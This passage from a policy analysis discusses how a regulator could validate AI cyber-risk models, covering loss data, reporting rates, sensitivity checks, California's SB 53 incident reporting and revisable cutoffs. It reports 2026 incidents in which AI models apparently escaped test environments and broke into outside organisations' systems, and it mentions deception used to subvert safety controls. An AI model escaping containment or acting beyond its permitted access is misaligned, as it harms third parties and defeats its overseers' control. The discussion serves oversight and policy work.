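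Attributing a rise to AI would be harder. New models keep appearing while attacks change for other reasons, so SaferAI advises recording both the best downloadable model and the best closed one at each date. Jackson and colleagues note that public databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part. As more criminals use AI, fewer attacks without it will remain to serve as a baseline.

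### Do the totals match recorded losses?

SaferAI's simplest test compares the damage a risk model predicts with recorded losses. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but consistently collected yearly loss figures do not change, the model needs review. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damage could hardly fail this test, which is one reason SaferAI uses numbers.

Most published predictions are much smaller than tenfold. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a leading model would add 14 percent to the cost of cybercrime. That cost could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so no yearly total could confirm or refute the prediction.

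Even if AI doubled the number of successful ransomware attacks, the effect could be hard to see in total losses. In SaferAI's model, recovery makes up about four-fifths of the cost of a successful attack. If recovery costs per attack halved in the same year, roughly as they did in one survey between 2024 and 2025, total losses would rise by only about 20 percent.

Counting attacks would therefore be a better test than adding up losses. In the invented extortion example, criminals succeed 10 times a year without AI, and the regulator's limit corresponds to 25 successes a year. One year of complete records would usually be enough to tell these rates apart. If the regulator treats 17 or more successes as an alarm, she would get a false alarm about 3 percent of the time when the true rate is still 10, and would miss a true rate of 25 about 4 percent of the time.

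But if only one victim in five reports the crime, she would expect two reports a year without AI and five at the limit. An alarm set at five reports would go off by chance in about 5 percent of years with no rise, and would miss a rise to the limit in 44 percent of years. Better reporting might improve her check more than a better risk model would.

Losses could stay flat even if AI helped attackers, since defenders may have improved just as fast. A review would have to find out which part of the risk model was wrong.

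### When the outcome is rare

Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with flood records. Jackson and colleagues explain that this is difficult for AI disasters because nobody can validate a risk model without outcomes to compare it with, and the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes. The 22 experts at their workshop did not resolve this problem, but proposed examining how the model behaves instead.

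A regulator can check the link by varying each input and seeing how much the result changes. In the extortion example, raising the chance of finding the files from 0.3 to 0.8 raises expected harm from $15 million to $40 million a year. A 10 percent error in the number of attempts changes the best guess of $25 million by only $2.5 million. The regulator should therefore spend her research budget on estimating the chance of finding the files. She can also check whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers.

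These checks can show that a model is fragile, but a stable model may still be wrong. Comparing independent models has the same weakness because both could be wrong, as SaferAI concedes.

The experts also disagreed about how detailed a risk model should be. A finer breakdown can show how the stages of an attack depend on one another, but it can also make a guess look precise, and several participants doubted that the data justify that much detail. They also did not settle whether skilled generalist forecasters can judge highly technical steps.

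*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts such difficulties by cause. Two of those closest to the regulator's problem are inferring real-world effects from test results and making risk models comprehensive when there is little history to draw on. The paper attributes both to a lack of scientific consensus. Other problems, such as the shortage of independent assessors, persist because organisations do not follow expert recommendations. An international standard on risk assessment already calls for independent review and for comparing predicted with actual outcomes.

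The regulator therefore has no agreed method for validating her risk model, but she could demand an independent review now. For rare disasters, a reasonable standard might require explicit assumptions, a conclusion that holds under plausible changes to them, and trials of the parts of the model that matter most.

### What recent incidents show about the scenarios

Recorded events can also show whether modellers chose the right scenarios. In November 2025 Anthropic described what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. SaferAI's nine scenarios covered this kind of attack, since they included espionage by a state's hackers. But SaferAI's simulated experts had estimated that the AI of October 2025 would slightly hinder skilled attackers, and the modelled harm in that scenario fell.

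The campaign is some evidence against that estimate, though a single case doesn't show that the attackers did more damage than they would have without AI. The fall was also probably partly an artefact of the language model's narrow ranges. The campaign would add very little to Anterola and colleagues' totals, because their measure of harm excludes stolen intellectual property.

The 2026 incidents are a harder test. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, an OpenAI model escaped a controlled test that summer and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said in July that its models had also left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations.

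SaferAI's formula begins with a number of human attackers, but no criminal started these attacks. SaferAI had acknowledged that its scenarios left out AI agents acting as attackers, and accepted the gap because such cases would probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. The incidents took place within those 12 months, which shows that the missing scenario was realistic, although its share of the harm may have been small, as SaferAI expected.

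The incidents are more awkward for Anterola and colleagues. Their exposure factor is lowest when a developer uses a model only internally, and they concluded that only internal use was clearly within their limit. Yet these models attacked outsiders while their developers were testing them. A factor that measures how easily criminals can reach a model cannot capture harm that the model does without them. To cover such cases, the regulator would have to add a separate term to her formula:

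added harm = harm from people misusing the model + (escapes per year × chance that an escape does damage × damage)

Strict access controls would reduce the first part and might do nothing for the second.

### What incident reports and evaluators could supply

The second part of the formula depends on data that companies hold, and California's SB 53 requires them to report some of it. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

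But the bar for an incident is high. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception counts if a model uses it against its developer to subvert safety controls. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stronger rules want a lower bar that would cover more events like the recent break-ins. Engadget reports that OpenAI also wants the law to require monitoring for such events during training and testing.

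A better definition would include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes. Suppose AI agents escape from tests 40 times in a year, enter an outside system eight times, and do no serious damage. A regulator who hears only about deaths and catastrophes receives no reports. If she hears about all 40 escapes, she knows how often they happen and that one in five reaches an outside system. She still knows little about how likely a break-in is to cause serious damage, because eight break-ins without serious damage are compatible with a chance as high as 31 percent per break-in.

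| Evidence | What it could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, including near misses | How often escapes and attacks happen, and which scenarios are missing | More reports may only mean better reporting |
| Records of how customers use a model | How many people attempt misuse, and how often safeguards fail | Developers hold the records |
| Security firms' data on attacks | Whether a stage of an attack succeeds more often | AI's role is often unclear |
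| Tests by independent evaluators | Whether a developer's score is right and comparable with its rivals' | Evaluators need deep access to the model |

Secrecy limits what outsiders can do with the reports. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public cannot obtain them through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, though possibly with trade secrets removed. The state will begin reporting on the incidents in 2027. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested a trusted intermediary, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation, and legal protection for companies that disclose a risk in good faith.

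Outside evaluators could check what companies report, but only if they are independent of those companies. Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers often choose and pay their assessors, and cite research suggesting that tests which examine only a model's answers miss some risks. In November 2026, California officials proposed giving licensed verification organisations enough access to test models throughout development and having them share their unredacted findings with state regulators, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature would have to approve the proposal.

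The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi co-wrote, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policies. It concludes that California still needs stronger evaluators and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Until then, a regulator could use the state's reports to find missing scenarios but could hardly use them to estimate how often those scenarios occur.

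### A cutoff that schedules its own revision

SB 53 already requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. A company might avoid having to justify changes to its cutoffs by leaving them out of its framework.

A 2025 report by an expert group that California's governor convened proposed reviewing thresholds every year or after any major advance, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. Jackson and colleagues' participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally wanted updates when new evidence appeared, not just on a fixed schedule. Suitable triggers would include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a core assumption.

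The regulator could combine these approaches by publishing each assumption behind her 60 percent cutoff, the evidence for it, and the finding that would make her reconsider it. In the extortion example, the cutoff assumes 1,000 attempts a year. If a reliable count found more, she would lower the cutoff enough to keep expected harm within her limit, and if attempts fell, she would raise it by the same rule.

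Fixing the triggers in advance would make it harder for either side to change the cutoff for convenience. It would also give companies some warning, since safeguards take months to build. Someone other than the companies would have to do the counting, because the companies would gain from low counts. The cutoff could also expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it with reasons, so that an outdated cutoff could not stay in force merely for lack of reports.
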